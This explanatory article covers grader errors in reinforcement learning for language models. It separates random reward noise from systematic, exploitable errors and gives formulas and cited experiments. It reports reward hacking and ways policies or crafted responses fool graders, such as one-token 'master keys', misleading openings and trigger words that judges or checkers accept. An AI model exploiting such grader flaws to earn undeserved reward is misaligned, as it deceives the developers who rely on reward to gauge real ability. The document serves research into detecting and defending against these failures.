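# Random reward noise and exploitable reward errors in reinforcement learning

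## How a reward error reaches the policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure assigns that behaviour a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Researchers first applied it to games and robots. Developers of large language models now use it to improve how their models answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

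In that project, a program scored each final answer by comparing it with the developers' stored answer. A checking program like this may reject a correct answer because of its notation, and a test suite may pass a program that fails on untested inputs. How much a wrong score matters depends on how training uses it.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response, so the policy is the probability distribution over responses that the model's parameters define. The same prompt can therefore produce many different responses, some better than others, and training depends on that variety.

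A widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. One round of it goes as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt. The group had 64 members in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.
2. A *grader* gives each response a reward, often simply 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected".
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own reward. The difference is the response's *advantage*.
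4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and responses with a negative advantage become less likely, with a stronger push for a larger advantage.
5. The updated policy samples new responses, and the round starts again.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With $\bar{r}$ for the group's average reward and $s$ for that standard deviation, the advantage of response $i$, whose reward is $r_i$, is

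$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The division rescales the advantages within a group but doesn't change their signs, so the plain difference is enough to trace an error's effect.

Suppose a group of four responses contains one right response and three wrong ones. A perfect grader gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the right response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If the grader mistakenly accepts one of the wrong responses, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average rises to 0.5. The accepted wrong response now has an advantage of +0.5, so the update makes it more likely. The right response's advantage falls from +0.75 to +0.5 because the average is higher, and the algorithm now treats the two responses identically.

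If the grader instead rejects the one right response, all four rewards are 0, so all four advantages are 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when a grader accepts every response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states more generally that when most of a group gets the same score, the group's contribution shrinks towards zero, however many of the responses were wrong.

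Most versions of the loop also include a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). It penalises the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the policy from before the training, and is normally meant to keep the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward. Its strength varies a great deal. *DeepSeekMath* gives it a weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* gives it 0.001, and in the longest reinforcement run there, of 10,400 steps, the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Updating the reference model this way means the penalty limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far it can end up. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a variant of GRPO, omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. So one can't assume that the loop keeps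 a policy near its starting behaviour.

### True reward, proxy reward and grader

The *true reward* is the reward the designer would give if every response were judged correctly. The *proxy reward* is the reward used in training, which may differ from the true reward. The true reward depends on what the designer cares about. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, that rewarding a correct answer based on flawed reasoning is right if the designer cares only about answers, but is a grading error if the designer cares about the reasoning.

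The grader is whatever issues the proxy reward. It may be a rule that compares answers, a test suite that runs the policy's code, a language model acting as judge, or a person. It may also be a *reward model*, which developers train on human or other judgements to predict the reward of a response. For one of the reward models in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI generated pairs of responses, had another language model compare each pair four times, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The reward model learned to score responses in line with those preferences. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for mathematics, code and logic, because it had found such models open to exploitation in large training runs.

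A grader that only accepts or rejects responses can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a bad response that the grader accepts and rewards, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad responses it accepts. A *false negative* is a good response that the grader rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of good responses it rejects. Both errors are common. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cover, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer; the rest were false negatives. In another, an automated attacker searched for false positives in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software-repair tasks, and found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

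Even careful human labelling produces errors. *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical reasoning steps marked by trained annotators, are incorrect. It adds that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal. In the four-response example, for instance, no step of the loop checks a reward before using it.

### When the reward rises and the work gets worse

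*Reward hacking* occurs when a system obtains a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a proxy reward as hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy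 reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Hardly any practical grader would meet this condition. But the theorem concerns only whether there is a change of policy that would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. It assumes nothing about the route training takes, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether a particular run will go wrong.

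In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe how a harmful change in a language model's policy can stay hidden during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check supplies the reward. They consider a grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The average reward is then the probability that the grader accepts a response, which is the probability of a right answer plus the probability of an accepted wrong one. Training increases this sum regardless of which part grows. For example, if acceptance climbs from 40% to 60% of responses while right answers fall from 35% to 20%, the recorded reward rises by half and the policy appears to have improved.

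An earlier mathematical analysis of GRPO shows that, under idealised conditions, it raises the probability of success above that of the reference model. Gupta and Joshi note that "success" can be any event that earns a reward of 1, so the result applies to mistakes that earn this reward as well as to correct work.

### Where the training examples come from

Many people's intuitions about wrong labels come from *supervised learning*, where a developer assembles the examples before training on them. To fine-tune a language model this way, the developer collects prompts and good responses to them, then trains the model to give those responses higher probability.

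*DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with a single formula. In both, each update averages over training examples, and each example contributes the parameter change that would make its response more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1 and the examples come from a fixed dataset. In GRPO, the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative, and the current policy generates the responses (*on-policy* training).

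The source of the training responses affects the result even when rewards are handled the same way. Shao and colleagues compared two procedures that both train on correct responses and discard incorrect ones. One sampled responses from the initial model, while the other, the on-policy version, sampled them from the model as it changed during training. The two did about equally well early in training, but the on-policy version was clearly ahead later. The researchers attribute this to the two pools of responses being nearly the same at first and then growing apart.

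A mislabelled example in a fixed dataset keeps the same share of the dataset however long training lasts. In on-policy reinforcement learning, however, an undeserved reward makes the policy produce that kind of response more often, which gives the grader more chances to repeat the mistake. An error rate that a developer measures before training therefore describes only the responses the policy gave at that point. Moya and colleagues find in their mathematical model that a larger share of accepted errors can increase the pressure towards still more of them, though they stress that continued growth is not guaranteed. This feedback may make errors in reinforcement learning a different kind of problem from errors in a dataset, or it may only make the same problem more severe.

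### Two graders

In a small example, a policy answers arithmetic problems. In 99% of its responses, it tries to work out the answer, and 30% of those attempts are right. The other 1% are wrong answers containing a stock phrase that appears in no other responses. A developer can train this policy with either of two graders.

Grader A flips the correct verdict with 10% probability, independently each time. Grader B is always right, except that it accepts anything containing a particular phrase.

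| Response | Number per 1,000 at the start | Chance that A accepts | Chance that B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, right | 297 | 90% | 100% |
| Honest attempt, wrong | 693 | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 10 | 10% | 100% |

In 1,000 responses from the untrained policy, A makes about 100 errors. It rejects about 30 correct answers and accepts about 70 wrong ones, of which perhaps one contains the phrase. B makes 10 errors, and in each it accepts a wrong answer that contains the phrase. About 20% of the responses A accepts are wrong, compared with roughly 3% for B. B is much more accurate than A on these responses by any ordinary measure.

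The example simplifies an experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that the models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with an error-free grader. They then repeated the training with faulty graders. Some flipped verdicts at random, and others accepted every response that contained a chosen word.

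Real graders make errors like Grader B's. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges on "master keys", responses that contain only a punctuation mark or a stock opening. Gupta and Joshi cite average false positive rates from that work of 80.6% for Meta's Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and their rates differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate for a newer judge.

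One position holds that a model learning from many examples can absorb a good number of wrong labels, so an imperfect reward is tolerable as long as it is right often enough. On that reasoning, both graders are usable and B is the safer choice. Gupta and Joshi found studies that support this view and others that report serious damage from faulty rewards. Whether learning also tolerates the biases of human raters is a separate dispute.

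The opposing position holds that errors a policy can learn to exploit differ from random ones. Nothing in a response causes Grader A's mistakes, so the policy cannot make them more frequent. The same response feature causes all of Grader B's mistakes, and it already appears in one of every hundred responses the policy produces.

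## Telling random errors from systematic and exploitable ones

Grader A's mistakes are random and Grader B's are not. Egashira and colleagues state the difference as a condition on probabilities. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $r^*$ for the true reward and $r$ for the proxy reward, where both rewards are 0 or 1. Errors are *random* if

$$P(r = 1 \mid x, y, r^*) = P(r = 1 \mid r^*)$$

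This condition means that the grader's chance of accepting a response depends only on how good the response is. The false-positive rate and the false-negative rate then describe the grader completely, and both stay constant whatever the policy learns to write. Strictly, the condition also requires the error to be drawn anew each time a response is graded, because an error that recurs whenever the same response comes back depends on that response.

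An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the prompt or the response. Grader B makes errors of this kind, as does a grader from Egashira and colleagues that accepts wrong answers close to the right number. The error rates of such graders can change during training, because the policy may learn to trigger the errors or avoid them.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its *trigger*, the property that sets it off, often enough for training to reinforce it. They don't give a threshold for "often enough", and whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the grader. Egashira and colleagues chose the word "python" as the trigger for one of their graders. Their base models wrote the word and learned to write it more. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote it during training, so the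 grader's error didn't affect what it learned.

### Three questions inside the word "noise"

Calling a reward error "noise" can mean that it is drawn afresh each time the grader scores a response, that it is unrelated to the response, or that the policy can't exploit it. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

An error can recur whenever the same response is graded, yet follow no recognisable feature. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose which verdicts to flip by hashing the reference answer and the response text, which turns them into an effectively arbitrary number. The same response therefore received the same verdict every time. But the grader accepted 20% of wrong responses whatever their format, so the accepted ones had no recognisable feature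 in common.

An error can also be systematic even if it varies between gradings. Egashira and colleagues tested graders that accepted responses containing a trigger word with a probability of 80% or 50%. The verdict on a single response could change between gradings, but the error still depended on the word.

Even when an error has a specific trigger, the policy may be unable to produce that trigger. The policy doesn't control which prompts it gets, so it can't cause an error that occurs only on prompts about one subject. Other triggers are hard to produce. When Egashira and colleagues built graders that accepted any response whose length fell within a set interval, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% throughout training in most settings.

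A common description of harmless noise is that it is *zero-mean*. Count a false positive as an error of +1, a false negative as −1 and a correct verdict as 0; the errors are zero-mean if they average to zero. This answers none of the three questions. On the 1,000 responses in the earlier example, the mean error is about +0.04 for random Grader A and, with 10 false positives, +0.01 for Grader B, so the exploitable grader is closer to zero-mean than the random one. If B also rejected ten right answers because of their notation, its mean error would be exactly zero, and the stock phrase would still earn a reward every time. (A reward model's fixed errors can likewise average to zero over all responses.)

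### Three tests, in order

To check whether a grader's errors are random, a developer can grade each response in a sample from the policy several times, keeping the prompt and the grader's settings unchanged. If the grader errs at random 10% of the time, two gradings of the same response will disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If the verdicts never change, the grader is repeating any errors it makes.

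*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a test of several model-based graders on 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid, in three independent trials. The baseline graders consistently missed the flawed statements in the invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. The paper concludes that these failures did not come from sampling noise.

This test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing which responses are right, but it can mislead in two ways. A rule or a test suite normally gives the same verdict each time, so the result is known in advance and doesn't show what the errors depend on. A judge whose verdicts vary may still favour a particular phrase, as the 50% trigger shows.

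**One way to tell random errors from systematic ones is to compare the grader with a more trusted grader and look for features that predict disagreement.** The trusted grader can be slow and expensive because it runs only on a sample. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses to mathematics problems, then checked its labels against those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

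Error rates have to be compared separately for right and wrong responses. Suppose a grader errs at random, accepting 30% of wrong responses and rejecting 5% of right ones. On easy prompts, where 90% of responses are right, it errs 7.5% of the time. On hard prompts, where 10% are right, it errs 27.5% of the time. The pooled errors seem to depend on difficulty, but the error rate among wrong responses is 30% on both kinds of prompt.

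Within each group, the developer can tabulate the disagreements by format, length, language or opening words, or fit a regression to them. *SEAL* (2024) regressed a reward model's scores on features of the text and estimated, for instance, that harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text. That regression identifies features associated with higher scores. To find the reward model's errors, the developer would instead regress its disagreements with the trusted grader on those features.

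The test can only find features that someone thought to list and that occur in the sample, so Huang and colleagues also wrote wrong answers designed to fool judges. They had fine-tuned a small judge, which raised its precision and recall on a fixed set of responses. But when wrong answers came with a misleading opening, such as an assistant vouching for the answer, the share it accepted rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. An ordinary sample would contain few such openings, so a comparison on one would have favoured the fine-tuned judge even though it was easier to fool this way.

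The trusted grader makes mistakes too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with a much larger set of extra tests. It audited all 2,821 rewarded programs from one model's training runs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% were actually wrong. In other cases the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, enforced a different convention or ran out of time. If the trusted grader is another language model, it may make the same mistakes as the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

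The developer samples the current policy and measures how often it produces each feature that predicts false positives. Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 responses from a base model, 16 for each of 640 questions, and found 510 three-token phrases that each appeared in between 5% and 15% of responses. So a policy has many common features that a faulty grader could happen to reward.

A sample of that size can miss rare triggers. If a feature is absent from 10,240 responses, its true frequency could still be about 0.03%. At that frequency, it would appear nearly 40 times in the 128,000 responses generated by a training run of 500 steps with 256 responses per step, as in those experiments. The developer also needs to repeat the count as training changes the policy.

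Cai and colleagues combine the second and third tests into one warning sign. They write that a correction that assumes errors are random becomes unreliable when superficial cues strongly predict the verdicts and also affect how likely the policy is to generate a response.

### Two graders with the same error rates

Graders C and D judge the same 1,000 responses, of which 300 are correct. C flips 10% of its verdicts at random. D rejects correct answers written as fractions and accepts wrong answers that start with "Solution:".

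| Responses | Number | C's errors | D's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, written as a fraction | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Right, written another way | 270 | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong, opening with "Solution:" | 70 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong, with another opening | 630 | 63 | 0 |

Both graders reject 30 of the 300 right responses and accept 70 of the 700 wrong ones. Each therefore has a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate of 10%, so any measure calculated from those two rates alone, including J, is the same for both. J is one minus the sum of the two rates, and it gives the share of the learning signal that remains when errors are random.

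Grading every response a second time distinguishes graders C and D, because C changes its verdict on about 180 responses and D on none. Comparing their verdicts with those of a trusted grader then shows what D's errors depend on. Among wrong responses, D accepts all 70 with the opening and none of the other 630, while C accepts 10% of each group.

The last test applies to each of D's two faults separately. If 7% of the policy's responses are wrong answers that open with "Solution:", a group of 16 contains at least one about 69% of the time. Whenever the group also contains a rejected response, the update makes that wrong answer more likely, so this fault is exploitable. The fault with fractions is not exploitable because it withholds rewards instead of giving undeserved ones, and the policy can avoid it by writing decimals.

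A small change to D shows why the first test isn't enough. Suppose 140 wrong responses open with "Solution:" and D accepts each of them half the time. D still accepts about 70 wrong responses, but when it grades every response twice, about 70 verdicts now change. A developer who ran only the first test might mistake D for a random grader.

### How real graders err

Published error figures are easy to misread because they use different denominators. *Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are right. *Recall* is the share of right responses that the grader accepts, or one minus the false-negative rate. Precision alone doesn't determine the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts. If 900 of 1,000 responses are right, a grader with 0.99 precision and 0.93 recall accepts about 8 of the 100 wrong responses, a false-positive rate of about 8%.

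| Grader | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based checkers, mathematics | About 1% or less of accepted responses | 7% to 14% of right responses | Huang and colleagues |
| The same checkers, general science | 2% or less of accepted responses | 42% to 65% of right responses | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based checker, 500 mathematics problems | 0 of 500 | 52 of 500 | Cai and colleagues |
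| Language model as judge, the same problems | 168 of 500 | 81 of 500 | Cai and colleagues |
| Original MBPP unit tests | 15.3% of accepted programs, judged by the extra tests | – | Zhang |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% of wrong responses | 39.2% of right responses | Gupta and Joshi |

Gupta and Joshi collect most of these figures in their survey. The primary papers confirm the figures for the three mathematics checkers, which have precision of at least 0.99 and average recall of 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93. The survey also reports 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for the model judge in the fourth row. Those percentages are shares of all 500 problems, so the judge's false-positive rate, which counts only the wrong responses, must be higher than 33.6%.

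The survey is a preprint based on a search for English-language work up to September 2026. Its distinction between random and systematic errors comes from a single controlled study by Egashira and colleagues. Of the 46 studies it covers that train a policy, 44 use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. This weakens the survey's conclusions about training more than its error figures, many of which come from direct audits of graders.

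On this evidence, rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting good answers, while unit tests and model judges tend to err by accepting bad ones. Each group has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi describe a rule-based mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. When language models wrote new unit tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. AceMath-7B-RM, a model judge, errs mostly by rejecting good answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on its type.

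Few of these errors are random, because most have a cause in the text. A rule-based checker in Huang and colleagues' study rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4. *TinyV* (2025) found that differences in language, formatting and notation caused most of the wrongful rejections it examined. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise warns that Math-Verify, a widely used checker, can fail on non-standard formatting.

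A weak test suite errs systematically, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang analysed 216 tasks and found no leak of this kind in 143 of them. On the tasks he had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were wrong, compared with 2.1% on the rest, so a single average error rate would misrepresent both groups.

Some errors are random, such as when a judge samples its verdict or a person presses the wrong button. The clearest cases are errors that researchers inject on purpose. Cai and colleagues assume random errors in their corrections, but they acknowledge that real graders' errors can depend on content, and they treat their two error rates as "effective" averages.

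### Why a measured error rate goes stale

Sort the policy's wrong responses into kinds. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of them and the grader accepts it with probability $p_k$, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Training changes the shares $w_k$. If errors are random, every $p_k$ is the same, so the rate stays constant, as it does for Grader A at 10%. Systematic errors make the rate change even though the grader is the same. Grader B starts by accepting 10 of 703 wrong responses, or 1.4%. If the phrase spreads to half of all responses and 30% of the rest are still right, B accepts 500 of 850 wrong responses, or 59%.

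False-negative rates also vary with the model being checked. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected a larger share of correct responses when they came from stronger models. They attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve, because the checker tends to misjudge answers to those questions.

Gupta and Joshi report a larger shift for a model judge that had no reference answer. Its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models producing the responses became stronger. But the study compared different models rather than following one policy through training. They only hypothesize that error also grows for graders that have a reference answer.

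Zhang found that the share of rewarded programs that are false positives can stay nearly constant during training. Over 400 steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it went from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend. An audit of 16 responses per task before training also predicted fairly well which tasks would give the most reward to incorrect programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Longer runs and larger models may behave differently. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and testing false positives and false negatives separately.

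## Estimating what random errors cost

Grader A is wrong about one response in ten, whatever the policy writes. How much these errors harm training depends on how clearly the grader still separates right responses from wrong ones. Theorists found the same dependence for supervised learning in the 1980s.

### Wrong labels in a fixed dataset

Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, studied learning a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples when a teacher flips each label independently with probability $\eta$. They showed that, with enough examples, a learner can succeed at any flip rate below one half by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

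The true rule disagrees only with the flipped labels, which make up a share $\eta$ of the total. A rival rule that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples disagrees with a larger share:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta) = \eta + \varepsilon\,(1-2\eta)$$

If the teacher flips 40% of labels at random and a rival rule is wrong on 5% of examples, the true rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and the rival with 41%. A large enough sample will reveal that difference. At a flip rate of 50%, every rule disagrees with half the labels, and more data doesn't help. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* describes the number of examples needed as a polynomial in $1/(1-2\eta)$, among other quantities, where $\eta$ is the flip rate. This term grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches one half.

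The limit is much lower if an adversary chooses the errors. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only about one kind of example, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the honest data, and an adversary writes a share $\beta$ of the training set. Honest examples of the disputed kind then make up $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ of the set. The adversary can spend its whole share on the same kind of example with the opposite label. The two labels become equally common when $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, or

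$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

At that point the learner cannot determine which rule is true, however much data it has. It can therefore tolerate maliciously chosen errors only up to about this rate, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed share of mistakes. For a target accuracy of 95%, the limit is 4.8%, compared with 50% for random flips.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017) showed that image classifiers can become accurate even when random labels far outnumber correct ones in their training data. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it has a simple explanation. Suppose there are ten classes, and each correct label comes with twenty labels drawn uniformly at random. The random labels give each class 2 votes on average, and the correct label gives the right class a third. About 18 of the 21 labels are wrong, but they are spread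 over nine classes. For a single image, a wrong class could easily come out ahead by chance, but over 1,000 similar images the right class would have about 3,000 votes and each other class about 2,000.

Consistent errors can make the wrong label the majority with far fewer mistakes than random errors would need. Suppose annotators label handwritten sevens with a crossbar as "1" twice as often as "7". Collecting more labels then only makes the majority for "1" more certain. If these sevens are 1% of the images, the dataset's overall error rate is below 1%, yet a classifier trained on it will learn to misread them.

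### Why random errors multiply the advantage by J

In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdicts take the place of the labels. Write $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate. If errors are random, a right response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. Cai and colleagues combine the two cases into one line:

$$E[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

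If $\bar{r}^*$ is the average true reward in the group, the average proxy reward $\bar{r}$ has an expected value of $\rho^+ + J\,\bar{r}^*$. Subtracting it to get the advantage cancels the $\rho^+$ terms:

$$E[r_i - \bar{r}] = J\,(r_i^* - \bar{r}^*)$$

So random errors multiply every expected advantage by $J$. As long as $J$ is positive, the update still favours right responses over wrong ones on average, but more weakly.

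Suppose three responses in a group of ten are right. A perfect grader gives the right ones an advantage of 0.70 and the wrong ones −0.30. Grader A accepts a right response 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so $J$ is 0.8 and the group's expected average reward is 0.34. The expected advantages are 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56 for right responses and 0.10 − 0.34 = −0.24 for wrong ones, which are 80% of the perfect grader's values.

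$J$, which statisticians call Youden's index, is also the grader's chance of accepting a right response minus its chance of accepting a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones. For a grader that flips both kinds of verdict at the same rate $\eta$, $J$ equals $1-2\eta$, the quantity in the supervised result.

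A grader's accuracy can be a poor guide to $J$. A grader that accepts 10% of responses at random has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 90%, so its $J$ is 0. If the policy is right only 1% of the time, about 89% of this grader's verdicts are correct, but they carry no information about which responses are right.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which random errors change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the expected update then shrinks by

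$$J \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde{\sigma}$ that of the rewards the grader gives. This formula treats the group as large enough for its average and standard deviation to match the policy's. With 30% of responses right and Grader A, the factor is 0.77 instead of 0.80. It falls further on prompts where the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

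### Turning J into a number of samples

A higher learning rate could make up for smaller advantages, but it would also enlarge the random part of each update. The developer needs more samples to get an equally precise update.

The random part of an average over $N$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the errors leave the variance of the rewards roughly unchanged, they multiply the signal by $J$ but leave the random part about the same size, so the developer needs about $1/J^2$ times as many samples to restore the original ratio between the two. That is 1.6 times as many at $J = 0.8$, 4 times at $J = 0.5$ and 25 times at $J = 0.2$.

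The assumption about variance holds when 30% of responses are correct, because Grader A raises the variance only from 0.21 to 0.22, but it fails on hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, then of 1,000 responses Grader A accepts about 9 correct ones and 99 wrong ones. The variance of the rewards rises almost tenfold, from 0.0099 to 0.096, and the number of samples needed rises about 15 times instead of 1.6. The same random error rate can therefore require few extra samples on moderately difficult problems and many on the hardest ones.

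A developer also has to measure $J$, and an error in $J$ has a magnified effect on $1/J^2$. El Mansouri and colleagues graded 747 right and 747 wrong answers with one reward model and estimated a false-positive rate of 21.6% and a false-negative rate of 32.4%, so $J$ is 0.46. By the usual normal approximation, the 95% margin is about 0.045 either way. The sample multiplier is then somewhere between 3.9 and 5.8. (El Mansouri and colleagues give a more cautious bound of 0.108, which would widen the range to between about 3 and 8.)

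All of this assumes that the grader draws its errors afresh each time. Only then, as Zhang notes, do they average out over training.

### The change of behaviour at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow training or also change where it ends up. They modelled GRPO by replacing the random sampling of responses with its average effect. In this model, the probability of a wrong response falls towards zero when $J$ is positive, stays constant when $J$ is zero, and rises towards one when $J$ is negative. A positive $J$ below 1 therefore only slows training. They estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as at $J = 1$.

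This figure is smaller than the fourfold increase that $1/J^2$ gives because the model has no sampling noise. Twice the steps would be enough if every update followed its expected direction exactly, but estimating that direction as precisely as before takes four times as many samples.

Rad and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. A test suite supplied the true verdicts, which the researchers flipped at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

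| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results clearly show the predicted change at $J = 0$. A grader only slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability to solve these problems. Above zero, the gains were roughly in line with $J$. The model made 73% of the clean run's gain at $J = 0.7$, and 40% or 23% at $J = 0.3$, depending on the kind of error.

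The two settings with $J = 0.3$ suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this with their theory of late training, but that theory predicts the opposite, with faster convergence when there are no false negatives. A more likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most responses are wrong, a grader that makes no false positives accepts very few responses, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the advantages.

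The experiment doesn't show whether noisy runs would eventually catch up, because accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where it would have ended up. Other evidence is mixed. Random errors mostly delayed learning in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, but Gupta and Joshi note that one model, OLMo, finished lower when the grader rejected half of all right answers.

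### Why some experiments find almost no cost

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report much greater tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and, for a randomly chosen share of questions, reversed the rewards of all four responses. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50%.

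Reversing 40% of the rewards gives $J = 0.2$, so by the sampling estimate, training should need 25 times as much data. Yet the noisy run levelled off within the same 150 steps. Another experiment by Lv and colleagues helps explain why. They stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy still reached 70.21% before it declined. They conclude that training mostly brought out reasoning that the model had learned in pretraining, which requires little information from the grader. Other researchers have reported gains for Qwen models from purely random rewards. The small gap on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the policy needs correct verdicts to improve.

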